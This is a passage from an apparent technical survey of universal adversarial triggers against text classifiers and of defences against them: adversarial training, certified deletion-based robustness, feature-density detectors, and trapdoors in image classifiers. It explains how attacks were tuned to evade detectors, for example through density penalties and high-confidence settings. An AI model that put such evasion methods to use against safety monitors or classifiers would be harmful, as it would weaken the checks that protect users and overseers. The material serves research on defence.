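Here t is the current phrase, x is a text and η is the step size. If a step takes the noise vector more than a distance of 10 from n_0, Π moves it back to that limit. Without this limit, the search could reach noise vectors unlike any used to train the generator, and the phrases would become incoherent. The generator's choice of words is discrete and so has no gradient, so Song and colleagues used a smooth approximation.

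The ranking score in step 5 is the classifier's accuracy plus 0.05 times the average loss per token under GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Lower scores are better, and one unit of GPT-2 loss counts as much as five points of accuracy. This step makes the triggers much more fluent and barely weakens the attack. For eight-word triggers on positive reviews, it lowered the GPT-2 loss from 8.80 to 6.85, which cuts the perplexity from about 6,600 to 940, while accuracy under attack rose by only 0.1 points. Among the 256 candidates for negative reviews, attack strength and fluency were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.08.

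The table shows the accuracy of a recurrent network on SST. All the attacks were meant to avoid a list of sentiment words.

| Trigger | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 82.6% |
| Best of 256 random phrases from the generator, 8 words | 43.2% | 39.7% |
| NUTS, 3 words | 43.0% | 20.0% |
| NUTS, 8 words | 27.0% | 8.6% |
| Search of the Wallace type, 3 words | 18.9% | 9.1% |
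| Search of the Wallace type, 8 words | 15.5% | 2.9% |

Making triggers more fluent weakens the attack. A three-word NUTS trigger leaves the classifier with more than twice as much accuracy as an unrestricted one. The eight-word triggers were "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" for positive reviews and "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" for negative ones. These are closer to English than "zoning tapping fiennes", but neither would pass as the start of a film review.

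It is less clear how well these triggers evade filters, because Song and colleagues compared average scores and didn't report how many triggers a filter would catch at a given false positive rate. NUTS triggers were closer to ordinary text than the unrestricted ones in word frequency and GPT-2 loss, and on SNLI their GPT-2 loss was even lower than that of ordinary hypotheses. Two online grammar checkers give only limited evidence. One found errors in 12.5% of the words in NUTS triggers for SST and 15.6% of the words in the unrestricted triggers. Each set had only 32 words, from triggers of three, five and eight words for two classes, so the percentages correspond to four errors and five.

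In the much larger study with human raters, Song and colleagues collected five judgements on each of 675 texts from crowd workers, who were paid one cent per judgement. The workers called 83% of the ordinary texts natural, compared with 44% of those with a NUTS trigger and 23% of those with an unrestricted trigger. If a rating of "unnatural" counts as an alarm, the raters had a TPR of 50% against NUTS (AUC 0.68) and 72% against the unrestricted attack (AUC 0.79), both at an FPR of 14%. NUTS triggers are therefore harder for people to spot, but people who read every text would still notice about half of them.

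### Whether the correct label survives

Arockiaraj and colleagues took a more direct route to natural triggers. They kept the 2019 search but allowed only words that fit common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun. They also changed the quantity that the search tries to maximise to

classifier loss − 0.00005 × perplexity + 5

The 5 doesn't affect which trigger is chosen. The perplexity penalty is mild, since a string with a perplexity of 5,000 scores only 0.25 lower than an otherwise equal string with a perplexity of 100. The penalty mainly rules out the most absurd strings, and the part-of-speech patterns probably do more to make the triggers readable.

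The resulting triggers cut accuracy to as low as 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones. NUTS's three-word triggers left accuracy much higher, at 43% and 20%, but the new triggers include "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and "fearlessly captivating vulnerability", whose words would sway any sentiment classifier. Even "bad bad bad" had cut accuracy on positive reviews to 38%, and random words had cut it to 11%. The fluent trigger also beat the study's own unrestricted gradient search, which reached 8.6%. Adding restrictions can't improve the best possible trigger, so the unrestricted search must have missed better ones, and some of the gain may come from differences in how thorough the two searches were.

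The more serious problem is that these triggers may change the correct label. One of the attacked positive reviews begins "As surreal as a dream and as detailed as a photograph". A reader who saw "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in front of it would probably call the review mixed, and might call it negative. Since two-class SST leaves out neutral sentences, many reviews with this trigger might have no correct label.

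The reviews that the trigger failed to flip suggest the same conclusion. Several of them make complaints and then dismiss them, like "corny, schmaltzy and predictable, but still manages to be kind of heartwarming". Arockiaraj and colleagues suspect that the classifier has learned to give more weight to what follows "but" or "still". If so, it sensibly treats the trigger as one more complaint that the reviewer goes on to dismiss.

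Song and colleagues barred sentiment words from their triggers, as Wallace and colleagues had in 2019, but triggers can still contain praise. When Song and colleagues reran the 2019 search for comparison, it returned "vividly riveting soar".

On SNLI, adding a fluent trigger can change the correct label. NUTS cut accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.06% by putting "he was jailed" in front of the hypothesis. But a premise about a man playing a guitar doesn't entail that he was jailed, so "entailment" is no longer the correct answer. Almost any fluent statement would have this effect, which may be why the best of 256 random phrases from the generator did nearly as well, at 0.09%. Contradiction pairs show the classifier's mistakes most clearly, because a hypothesis that contradicts the premise still does so with another claim added. On those pairs NUTS was much weaker, leaving 55% accuracy with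 three words and 27% with eight.

Neither study directly checked whether the texts kept their true labels after the trigger was added. Song and colleagues asked raters whether a text seemed natural, not whether it was positive or negative, and Arockiaraj and colleagues measured only the classifier's accuracy. Asking people to label the texts with the trigger in place, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did for word-replacement attacks, would cost little and would show how many of the successful attacks left the true label unchanged.

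### Adversarial training

A defender who can't filter triggers out can try to teach the classifier to ignore them. Adversarial training adds attacked texts to the training data with their correct labels. For universal triggers, the ideal version would find the model parameters θ that give

min over θ of max over t of E [ L(y, f_θ(t; x)) ]

This means choosing the classifier with the lowest loss under the trigger t that hurts it most. Nobody can solve this exactly, so the defender alternates between searching for triggers against the current model and training the model on texts that contain them. The defender needs new triggers in each round because the old ones stop working.

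Arockiaraj and colleagues ran 100 such rounds on SST in about two hours, using attacks that pushed negative reviews toward "positive". Accuracy under attack rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly, from 82.5% to 83.9%. Runs stopped after 20 rounds had reached only 11% to 23% under attack. The best version was trained only on texts with triggers. Versions that also kept the original texts reached 33% under attack, and their ordinary accuracy fell to about 78%.

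Their abstract gives the gain as 12% to 48%. The 12% appears to be the accuracy on negative reviews under their fluent trigger, whereas the retraining experiment used ordinary triggers of the 2019 type and started from 3.0%. Either way, the retrained classifier did no better under attack than random guessing between two classes. Part of the gain may also have come from the classifier simply learning to answer "negative" more often. Arockiaraj and colleagues define accuracy over reviews of the attacked class only, and if they did the same here, such a change would raise accuracy both with and without the attack. Reporting the accuracy on positive reviews would have shown whether this happened.

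Retraining also tends to protect better against attacks like those used in training than against others. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier trained with FreeLB, a method that shifts word embeddings slightly in harmful directions during training. On 200 IMDB film reviews, its accuracy was 94% without an attack and 73% under an attack that can insert words, but only 6% under one that replaces words with plausible alternatives. When detecting unreliable news, however, it kept at least 87% accuracy under all five attacks. None of these attacks was universal, so the figures don't show how FreeLB would fare against a trigger, but they do show that a good result against one attack is a poor guide to results against others.

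### A guarantee against inserted words

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits, known or unknown, can change the prediction. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) gives such a proof for text classifiers with any number of classes. It builds on *RS-Del* (2023), which introduced the underlying method and applied it to malware detection.

The method makes many copies of a text and deletes each word of each copy with probability p. A classifier labels what is left of every copy, and the most common label wins. Let μ₁ be the winning class's share of the votes and μ₂ the runner-up's. An attacker can then insert up to r words anywhere in the text without changing the prediction, where

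r = ⌊ log_p ( 1 / (1 + μ₁ − μ₂) ) ⌋

and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The proof is short. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes all r inserted words, and what remains is just what the original text could have produced. The winning class therefore keeps a share of at least p^r μ₁. In the worst case, every copy that still contains part of the trigger votes for the runner-up, which gives it at most p^r μ₂ + (1 − p^r). The winner stays ahead as long as p^r (1 + μ₁ − μ₂) is greater than 1, and solving for r gives the formula.

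With p = 0.9, the guarantee covers six inserted words if the vote is 95% to 5%, and four if it is 80% to 20%. Even a unanimous vote gives no more than six, so covering something as long as the 32-token suffixes used against Jev would require deleting about 98% of the text. The program estimates the true vote shares from a sample of copies and uses cautious bounds, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

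The formula uses the votes on the clean text, but a service has only the text it receives. For that case the formula becomes r = ⌊log_p(1 − μ₁ + μ₂)⌋. It guarantees that if someone made the received text by inserting up to r words, the original would have had the same prediction. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the two cases are linked because inserting and deleting words are inverse operations. With p = 0.9 and a vote of 95% to 5% on the received text, the guarantee covers up to 21 inserted words.

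The table shows how much the defence lowers accuracy. The median guarantee is the number of edits (insertions, deletions or replacements) that the defence covers for a typical text when p = 0.9.

| Dataset | Average length | No defence | p = 0.9 | Median guarantee | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 words | 94.8% | 91.7% | 3 edits | 25.1% |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 words | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 edits | 68.0% |
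| Spam emails | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 edits | 84.2% |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 words | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 edits | 86.9% |

An attacker who can only insert words is easier to guard against. At p = 0.9, a vote clear enough to withstand two edits of any kind will also withstand at least three insertions, so no three-word trigger can change the answer for about half of the IMDB reviews. The defence lowers ordinary accuracy on the reviews by about five points. The loss is much smaller for spam, presumably because a spam email contains many separate signs of spam and a tenth of its words is usually enough to recognise it.

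The defence in *CERT-ED* would probably be of little use on the short sentences that most trigger attacks target. Deleting 90% of an average SST sentence would leave about two words, and the paper gives no results for SST. *AdaptDel* deletes more from long texts than from short ones, which raised the average guarantee on IMDB from 2.35 to 2.86 edits with almost no further loss of accuracy. For spam, a version that tunes the deletion rate for each range of lengths raised the average guarantee from 5.0 to 12.4 edits and lowered accuracy by about one point.

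Certifying a text also takes a lot of computation, because the classifier has to run 5,000 times. For an IMDB review, this took 3.3 seconds on a high-end graphics processor with CERT-ED and 1.8 seconds with the tuned version of AdaptDel. The shortened texts reduce the computation per run, but the total is still high for a service that handles millions of messages.

The certificate in *CR-UTP* (2024), which is designed for universal triggers, also holds only while the number of altered words stays below a threshold. An earlier framework, Text-CRS, offers a certificate for inserted words, but Huang and colleagues calculated that it covers no arbitrary insertions in texts of more than two words. Text-CRS limits how far words may move in total, and inserting a single word at the front of a text moves all the others by one place, which already exceeds the limit.

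Even a sound guarantee against triggers also covers meaningful additions. If three inserted words can never change the prediction, then adding "not" to a sentence can't change it either, even when it should. Huang and colleagues note that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, whereas signs of fake news are usually spread across the text. This kind of guarantee therefore suits spam and fake news detection better than classifying film reviews.

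## Detectors that compare hidden features with those of ordinary inputs

A fluent trigger may get past a filter that checks only the text, but to change the prediction it must change the classifier's hidden features, because the last layer uses only those features. Feature-distribution detectors look for this change. The defender records the hidden features of many ordinary inputs, estimates the region they occupy, and flags any new input whose features fall outside it. The classifier needs no retraining, and the extra computation is small compared with voting over thousands of shortened copies of each input.

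These detectors all assume that adversarial inputs have hidden features unlike those of ordinary inputs. This is plausible, since training only shapes the features of inputs that resemble the training data, and an altered input could have very different ones. But an attacker who wants a positive review classified as "negative" could also give it the same features as an ordinary negative review, and the detector could not tell the two apart. Most of these detectors, and most attempts to evade them, come from research on images.

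### Distance from the nearest class

Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance corrected for how the features usually vary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used it in a detector for image classifiers:

1. Run the training inputs through the classifier and record the hidden features f(x) of each.
2. Average these vectors within each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
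3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. It records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.
4. Score a new input by its distance from the nearest class mean, and flag it if the score is below a threshold.

The score is

M(x) = max over c of − (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Suppose a sentiment classifier has only two hidden features. Each has a variance of 1, and they tend to rise together, with a covariance of 0.8. For a difference (a, b) from a class mean, the squared distance is then (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36. The mean is (3, 3) for positive reviews and (0, 0) for negative ones, and two new reviews arrive:

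- Review A at (4, 4) differs from the positive mean by (1, 1), so its squared distance is (1 + 1 − 1.6) / 0.36 = 1.1.
- Review B at (4, 2) differs from it by (1, −1), so its squared distance is (1 + 1 + 1.6) / 0.36 = 10.

A and B are both much further from the negative mean than from the positive mean, so their scores are −1.1 and −10, respectively. They are equally far from the positive mean in ordinary distance, but B scores lower because it has one feature high and the other low, which is rare among real reviews. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 5% of ordinary reviews score below −6. A threshold of −6 would flag B but not A.

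Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect Gaussian features. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class, the class probabilities take exactly the form that a neural network's last layer computes. A network with such a layer need not have Gaussian features, but they found that assigning each image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's own output. This shows that the fitted distributions separate the classes well, but not that adversarial images fall outside them.

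The full detector computes a score at several layers and adds the scores up, using weights learned from examples of attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images of ten kinds of object, it had an AUC of 0.96 against the strong attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for images. (The paper's introduction gives nearly the same figure, but as the share of attacks detected at a 5% FPR, which is probably a mistake.) Learning the weights from a simple one-step attack instead lowered the AUC to 0.94 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, and from 0.92 to 0.78 against another attack, DeepFool. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

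### Spacing of the nearest neighbours

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how an input's neighbours are spaced instead of how far away they are. On a flat sheet of evenly scattered points, doubling the radius of a circle gives about four times as many neighbours. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a sphere gives eight times as many. The growth rate therefore reveals the number of dimensions, and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates it around a single point:

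LID(x) = − [ (1/k) Σ log( r_i / r_k ) ]⁻¹

Here r_i is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs over the k nearest. With neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID is 1.7. With neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is 8.5, because no neighbour is close and all four are at similar distances.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have a high LID. Natural images vary in relatively few ways, so their features should lie near a surface with few dimensions. An attack can change every pixel independently, which tends to push the image slightly off that surface, where its neighbours come from several parts of the data. In their example, an ordinary point and an adversarial one had the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, the same average distance to them and the same estimated density, but the ordinary point had a LID of 1.53 and the adversarial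 one 4.36.

Their detector compares each image with a random batch of 100 ordinary ones, computes its LID at every layer, and passes these values to a simple classifier trained on ordinary, noisy and adversarial images. Against the Carlini and Wagner attack, it had an AUC between 0.98 and 0.99 on three image collections. A detector that combined density and uncertainty scored between 0.91 and 0.95.

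Ma and colleagues also tried to evade their LID detector by adding a penalty for high LID to the attack's loss. The attack failed on at least 95.7% of images when the detector used one layer, and on all of them when it used every layer. They had presented LID as a way to study adversarial images rather than as a finished defence, but this result made it look like a strong one.

### Density estimation for text

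*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) applied the Gaussian approach to BERT and RoBERTa. These models represent each text with 768 hidden features, many of them nearly redundant. The features' variance is only about 10⁻¹² in some directions, and inverting the covariance matrix turns these tiny variances into enormous weights. Yoo and colleagues calculated that the resulting score could magnify small errors in the class means by a factor of up to a billion. A few odd training texts also pull the estimated means and covariances away from those of most texts.

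Their method, robust density estimation (RDE), deals with both problems before fitting the distributions:

1. Take the hidden features of 8,000 training texts.
2. Reduce the 768 features to 100 with kernel principal component analysis, which keeps the directions, including curved ones, that account for most of the variation.
3. In each class, find the subset of slightly more than half the texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. These are roughly the texts that fill the smallest volume, so the outliers drop out.
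4. Compute a mean and a covariance matrix for each class from that subset.
5. Score a new text by its probability density under the Gaussian for its predicted class, and flag it if the density is low.

Fitting takes about 25 seconds and requires no examples of attacks, which is an advantage over the image detectors above.

To test RDE, Yoo and colleagues built a public benchmark from four datasets, four classifiers and four attacks that replace words. One of the attacks, TextFooler, cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 91.9% to 0.6%. For the main test, they drew ordinary and attacked texts from separate parts of the test set, in roughly equal numbers, and left out attacks that failed to change the prediction. RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations they tried. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 10% when TextFooler attacks BERT.

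| Detector | IMDB | AG News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 48.7% | 75.7% | 31.7% |
| Word frequency | 84.6% | 82.4% | 60.8% |
| Gaussian fit without steps 2 and 3 | 86.3% | 77.8% | 33.3% |
| RDE | 96.6% | 95.8% | 66.1% |

An FPR of 10% is high. With 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs, as in the earlier example, only about one in a hundred of the IMDB detector's alarms would be actual attacks. The SST column is the most relevant to triggers because many trigger experiments use these short sentences. On SST, RDE misses a third of the attacks, and about half when the attack uses BERT to choose the replacement words. Yoo and colleagues suspect that RDE misses so many because the sentences are short.

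### Ten detectors that attackers evaded

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 tests of ten image detectors from seven papers had already given good reason to doubt such scores. All ten failed against an oracle attacker. Six were also much less effective than their makers believed against an attacker who didn't know the detectors existed. In the table, "digits" means MNIST handwritten digits and "photos" means CIFAR-10.

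| What the detector used | Attacker unaware of it | Oracle attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on digits | Always succeeded, with changes 10% larger |
| A second network that reads the image | Caught 98% on digits | Always succeeded, with changes about 10% larger |
| A second network that reads inner layers | Caught 81% on photos, at a 28% FPR | Succeeded, with changes 34% larger |
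| Principal components of the pixels | Worked on digits, not on photos | Succeeded by changing only the main components |
| A classifier that sees only the main components | Not tested | Easier to attack than an ordinary image network |
| Principal components of inner layers | Caught 62% on digits, at a 37% FPR | Had already failed |
| A statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Found no difference, even with 10,000 photos | Had already failed |
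| Density in the last hidden layer | Worked on digits, not on photos | Succeeded on digits, with changes 86% larger |
| Disagreement between randomised runs | Caught 75% on digits, 95% on photos | 98% success, with changes 80% larger on digits and about five times larger on photos |
| Blurring the image before classifying it | Undid 80% of the weakest attacks | Succeeded, with no larger changes |

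The pixel-based detector relied on a real statistical difference, but one that came from a quirk of the dataset. Principal components are the directions in which a dataset varies, ordered from most to least variation, and adversarial digits had unusual values along the last ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the edges of the images, which are almost always blank in MNIST but not after an attack. An attacker could therefore evade the detector by leaving the edges unchanged.

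The density detector is the closest relative of RDE and the Mahalanobis method. It scores an image by how near its last hidden features are to those of training images with the same predicted label:

density(x) = (1/|X_t|) Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² )

Here h gives the hidden features, X_t is the set of training images with label t, the sum runs over every image s in that set, and σ controls how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. In 80% of cases on photos, the attacked image had a higher density than the original, although the attacker had not tried to raise it, so the assumption shared by feature-distribution detectors was false for these images.

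On digits the detector did work, so Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly. They first made an ordinary adversarial image and then adjusted it by gradient descent with an extra term in the loss:

max( −log density(x′) − ε, 0 )

They set ε so that this penalty disappears once the attacked image x′ has a higher density than half of the training images. The resulting images evaded the detector, though the changes were becoming visible to people. The attack worked just as well when the attacker lacked the defender's data and estimated the density from a separate sample about a twentieth as large, so keeping the detector's parameters secret would have protected it very little. An attacker could evade a Mahalanobis detector in the same way, since its score is also a smooth function of the hidden features.

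A failed attack, however, can make a detector seem more robust than it is. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the randomised detector left 60% of the adversarial images detected. It combined the detector's score with the classifier's, but the two varied on such different scales that no single weighting suited both, and gradient descent made poor progress. They then dropped the combined score and looked for images that fooled many randomised copies of the network at once, which succeeded 98% of the time.

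### Raising the attack's confidence

The failed attack on LID was misleading in a similar way. The Carlini and Wagner attack looks for a small change to the image that also reduces

max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

Z(x′)_i is the classifier's score for class i before it converts the scores to probabilities, and t is the target class. With the confidence setting κ at 0, the attack stops raising the target's score relative to the others once it equals the highest score of any other class. The resulting image lies at the border between two classes, where ordinary images are rare. With κ at 50, the attack continues until the target's score is 50 points higher than any other, which moves the image far past the border.

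Ma and colleagues had used only the lowest setting. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) raised it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found that LID no longer detected the attacks, even though the attacks ignored the detector. An attacker therefore didn't need to penalise LID, which had made the attack harder to optimise, perhaps because the score depends on which images are the nearest neighbours, and these change abruptly as the image moves.

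Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, while comparing LID with their own trapdoor defence for images. At the default setting of 0 and an FPR of 5%, LID caught 81% to 91% of these attacks on four classifiers. At a setting of 50, it caught fewer than 2% on every classifier. If the threshold was still set for a 5% FPR, LID flagged ordinary images more often than adversarial ones.

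A defender might respond by training the detector on more confident attacks. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tried this in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They trained one set of LID detectors on the exact attack and confidence setting that each would face, which a real defender could not know, and another set on a mixture of all the settings. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

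| Confidence setting | AUC, matched training | Attacks caught, matched training | Attacks caught, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 89% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 43% | 43% |
| 30 | 0.83 | 43% | 44% |
| 40 | 0.83 | 40% | 42% |

Even with matched training, the detector missed more than half of the confident attacks, despite an AUC of 0.83. Mixed training didn't help it detect confident attacks and ruined its performance on weak ones. Probably no simple rule based on LID scores can separate both kinds of attack from ordinary images. Lu and colleagues don't report the false positive rates, so the detector's true performance could be somewhat better or worse.

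Attacks generated on a different network also transferred to the target classifier. On images of digits, the most confident of these attacks fooled the classifier about 98% of the time, and the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector caught fewer than a third of them. An attacker could therefore defeat both the classifier and the detector without access to either.

Other detectors share LID's weakness. *ML-LOO* (2019), which proposes a rival detector, reports that the Mahalanobis and density methods also did poorly when the attacks varied in confidence. Ma and colleagues' results contain a hint of this. Their uncertainty detector, when trained on a one-step attack, had an AUC of only 0.03 against a 50-step attack, so it nearly always rated the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary images. They suggested that the extra steps had moved the images well past the class boundary. Many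 more image defences have been developed since then, but Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, still found that each tends to work against particular attacks and none against all.

### How well text detectors have been tested

Few researchers have run adaptive attacks on text detectors that don't use trapdoors. Yoo and colleagues ran one on their own detector, RDE. Word-replacement attacks normally stop as soon as the label changes, so the team made two of them, TextFooler and PWWS, continue until the classifier gave the wrong class a probability above 90%. On IMDB reviews, this lowered RDE's AUC from 0.986 to 0.929 for RoBERTa under TextFooler, and by 0.03 to 0.05 in the other three tests. This loss is much smaller than LID's on images. A word-based attack can't move the hidden features as freely as one that adjusts every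 pixel, but this test was also much milder than an attack with a confidence setting of 50.

The stronger attacks also had to replace more words, so the detectors based on perplexity and word frequency became slightly better at catching them. Against PWWS on RoBERTa, the word-frequency detector overtook RDE. This supports combining a feature-based detector with one based on the text itself. Yoo and colleagues also recovered part of the loss by briefly retraining the classifier on 80 attacked texts.

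None of these attacks tried to raise the density itself. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access could easily evade RDE by doing so, but they tested only an approximation, in which the attack continued until the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer exceeded 99%. They report that this attack evaded RDE but made the grammar worse and changed the meaning more, so a human reader or another detector could catch it. These drawbacks matter less for a trigger, because "zoning tapping fiennes" is already ungrammatical and the original review follows it unchanged.

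Work from 2025 fills little of this gap. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) describes a detector based on word importance and the stability of a text's embedding, and evaluates it on attacks that edit words or characters. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) targets text detectors by altering a text so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still gives the right answer. An attacker could use this to flood human reviewers with false alarms or make operators distrust the detector, but the paper doesn't show whether a harmful text can evade the detector.

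Almost all of these scores come from attacks that edit a text's existing words, so they may not carry over to triggers. A standard word-replacement attack stops once the text is just past the class boundary, where its features are likely to look unusual. A trigger search keeps reducing the average loss over a batch, so many of the texts end up far inside the target class. BERT's predictions on the Subjectivity data were more confident with a trigger than without one, which is the condition under which the image detectors failed. But a trigger also adds the same few words to every text, which could push some hidden features to values that ordinary texts never reach. Yoo and colleagues' benchmark contains no triggers, so it can't show which effect is stronger. Le and colleagues did test LID and an uncertainty detector on triggers, as baselines for DARCY.

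## Trapdoors planted in image classifiers and the attacks that evaded them

Detectors such as LID and RDE work only if adversarial inputs happen to have unusual hidden features. Shan and colleagues planted trapdoors in image classifiers to control what those features would be. The attacker still fools the classifier, but the defender can recognise the image as adversarial. Le and colleagues later adapted the idea to text.

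### Planting a trapdoor

The trapdoor is a faint pattern of random noise. To protect a single class, Shan and colleagues used a square of 6 × 6 pixels in the bottom right corner of the image. To protect every class, they gave each one its own pattern of five smaller squares scattered across the image. They blended the noise δ into an image x pixel by pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

The blending weight m is usually 0.1 inside the squares and 0 everywhere else. A pixel with a brightness of 200 (out of 255) and a noise value of 50 becomes 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185, a change that is hard to see.

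The defender then trains the classifier on ordinary images and on images with the trapdoor Δ added, looking for the parameters θ that give

min over θ of ℓ(y, F_θ(x)) + λ · ℓ(y_t, F_θ(x + Δ))

The first term is the usual loss for the correct label y. The second is low when the classifier assigns y_t, the class that the trapdoor protects, to any image with the trapdoor, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the experiments, adding the trapdoor to test images produced the intended label more than 97% of the time. For traffic signs, planting failed only with fewer than about three trapdoored images per hundred clean ones.

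Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to label a "yield" sign as "stop". The attack changes the pixels in whatever direction lowers the loss for "stop". Training has made the trapdoor work on every image, so from any starting image, some direction should lower this loss steeply. Shan and colleagues expected gradient descent to follow that direction into a large new minimum of the loss, rather than into one of the smaller minima the classifier would have had without the trapdoor.

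The attacker doesn't have to reproduce the squares for this to happen, and often can't. The single-class trapdoor changes 36 pixels by up to about 25 brightness levels, but four of the six attacks tested could change each pixel by at most 8. The attacked image should resemble the trapdoor in its hidden features rather than its pixels.

### The signature and the threshold

After training, the defender adds the trapdoor to many images and averages their hidden features. The average is the trapdoor signature:

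S_Δ = E[ g(x + Δ) ]

Here g(x) is the vector of hidden features just before the output. For each new image, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the image's features and the predicted class's signature, and raises an alarm if the similarity is above a threshold φ. The defender sets φ by measuring this similarity for many ordinary images. For a false positive rate of 5%, φ is the value that 95% of these similarities fall below.

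Suppose a classifier has only two hidden features and answers "stop" whenever they add up to more than 6. The signature for "stop" is (6, 2) and the threshold is 0.8. Two images arrive:

- A real stop sign at (2, 5) has a similarity of 0.65 to the signature, so it passes.
- An attacked yield sign at (5, 2) has a similarity of almost 1, so the detector flags it.

The features add up to 7 in both cases, and the classifier's confidence is the same. The detector can distinguish the two cases only because the attack raised the first feature, as the trapdoor does, rather than the second.

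### Detection rates against attackers who don't know

Shan and colleagues distinguished three kinds of attacker, much as Carlini and Wagner had, and gave all of them full access to the classifier. A "static" attacker is unaware of the defence, a "skilled" attacker knows how it works but not what the trapdoors look like, and an "oracle" attacker knows each trapdoor exactly, including its signature. Shan and colleagues assumed that the detector stays secret, but an attacker who has the classifier and the signature lacks only the detector's threshold.

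The first tests used six attacks by static attackers on four image datasets. The attacks included a single gradient step (FGSM), many small gradient steps (PGD), the Carlini and Wagner attack, and a search that tries random changes and needs no gradient (SPSA). The table gives the detection rate, at an FPR of 5%, for whichever attack was hardest to detect. It also gives the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images before and after planting a trapdoor for every class.

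| Images | Classes | Lowest detection rate, one class protected | Lowest detection rate, all classes protected | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 99.2% → 98.6% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 93.8% | 95.6% | 97.3% → 96.3% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 96.4% | 94.0% | 87.3% → 86.9% |
| Faces (YouTube) | 1,283 | 96.8% | 94.8% | 99.4% → 98.8% |

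Even 1,283 trapdoors in one face classifier barely affected its accuracy, and training took at most 50% longer. At a false positive rate of 2%, the detector caught at least 88% of the images from every attack. When Shan and colleagues ran the same comparison on a traffic-sign classifier without trapdoors, the attacked images were no more similar to the signature than ordinary ones, so the trapdoor had changed where the attacks converged.

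Trapdoors also withstood the high-confidence attacks that had defeated LID. The detector caught 97% to 100% of Carlini and Wagner attacks at every confidence setting from 0 to 100, and all of them at settings above 80. Shan and colleagues suggest that a high-confidence attack is more likely to continue past small natural minima to the large planted one.

The six attacks were less varied than they appear. Shan and colleagues call one of them, BPDA, the strongest known attack. BPDA gets around defences that block the gradient by substituting a smooth approximation for the part of the model that has no gradient. A trapdoored classifier is an ordinary network whose gradient isn't blocked, so BPDA had nothing to get around and probably amounted to a second run of PGD. None of the six attacks tried to keep the features away from the signature.

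### What the theorem proves

Shan and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They call a trapdoor effective if, for any image x that the classifier doesn't already assign to the target class,

Pr( F(x + Δ) = y_t ) ≥ 1 − μ

where μ is a small number. Their Theorem 1 concerns an attacked image A(x) whose features point in nearly the same direction as those of the trapdoored image x + Δ, so that the cosine similarity between the two is close to 1. It concludes that the attack then succeeds with the same probability, at least 1 − μ.

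This is close to a restatement of how a classifier works, since two images with nearly the same hidden features will nearly always get the same label. The proof also requires the two vectors to be nearly equal, which a high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee. In the two-feature example, (0.5, 0.2) points the same way as (5, 2), but its features add up to only 0.7, so the classifier would not label it "stop". Requiring the vectors to be close in length as well as direction would fix this.

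The larger problem is that the theorem shows that images resembling the trapdoor succeed as attacks, while detection depends on the converse, that successful attacks resemble the trapdoor. In the example, a yield sign that an attacker moved to (2, 5) would count as a "stop" sign without resembling the signature at all. The training loss doesn't discourage such attacks either, because it rewards the classifier for learning a new weakness but not for losing the old ones these attacks exploit.

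Theorem 2 extends the result to the realistic case in which the defender plants the trapdoor with one set of images and the attacker uses another. If the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between the two image distributions, the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − (μ + ρ). With μ at 3% and ρ at 5%, this lower bound is 92%. Like the first theorem, Theorem 2 covers only attacks that already resemble the trapdoor.

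Shan and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that they have not proved that an attacker will always follow the trapdoors, and they rely on experiments for that step. Their abstract is less careful and presents the analysis as proof that attacked images will have features very similar to the trapdoor's.

### Attempts to remove the trapdoor

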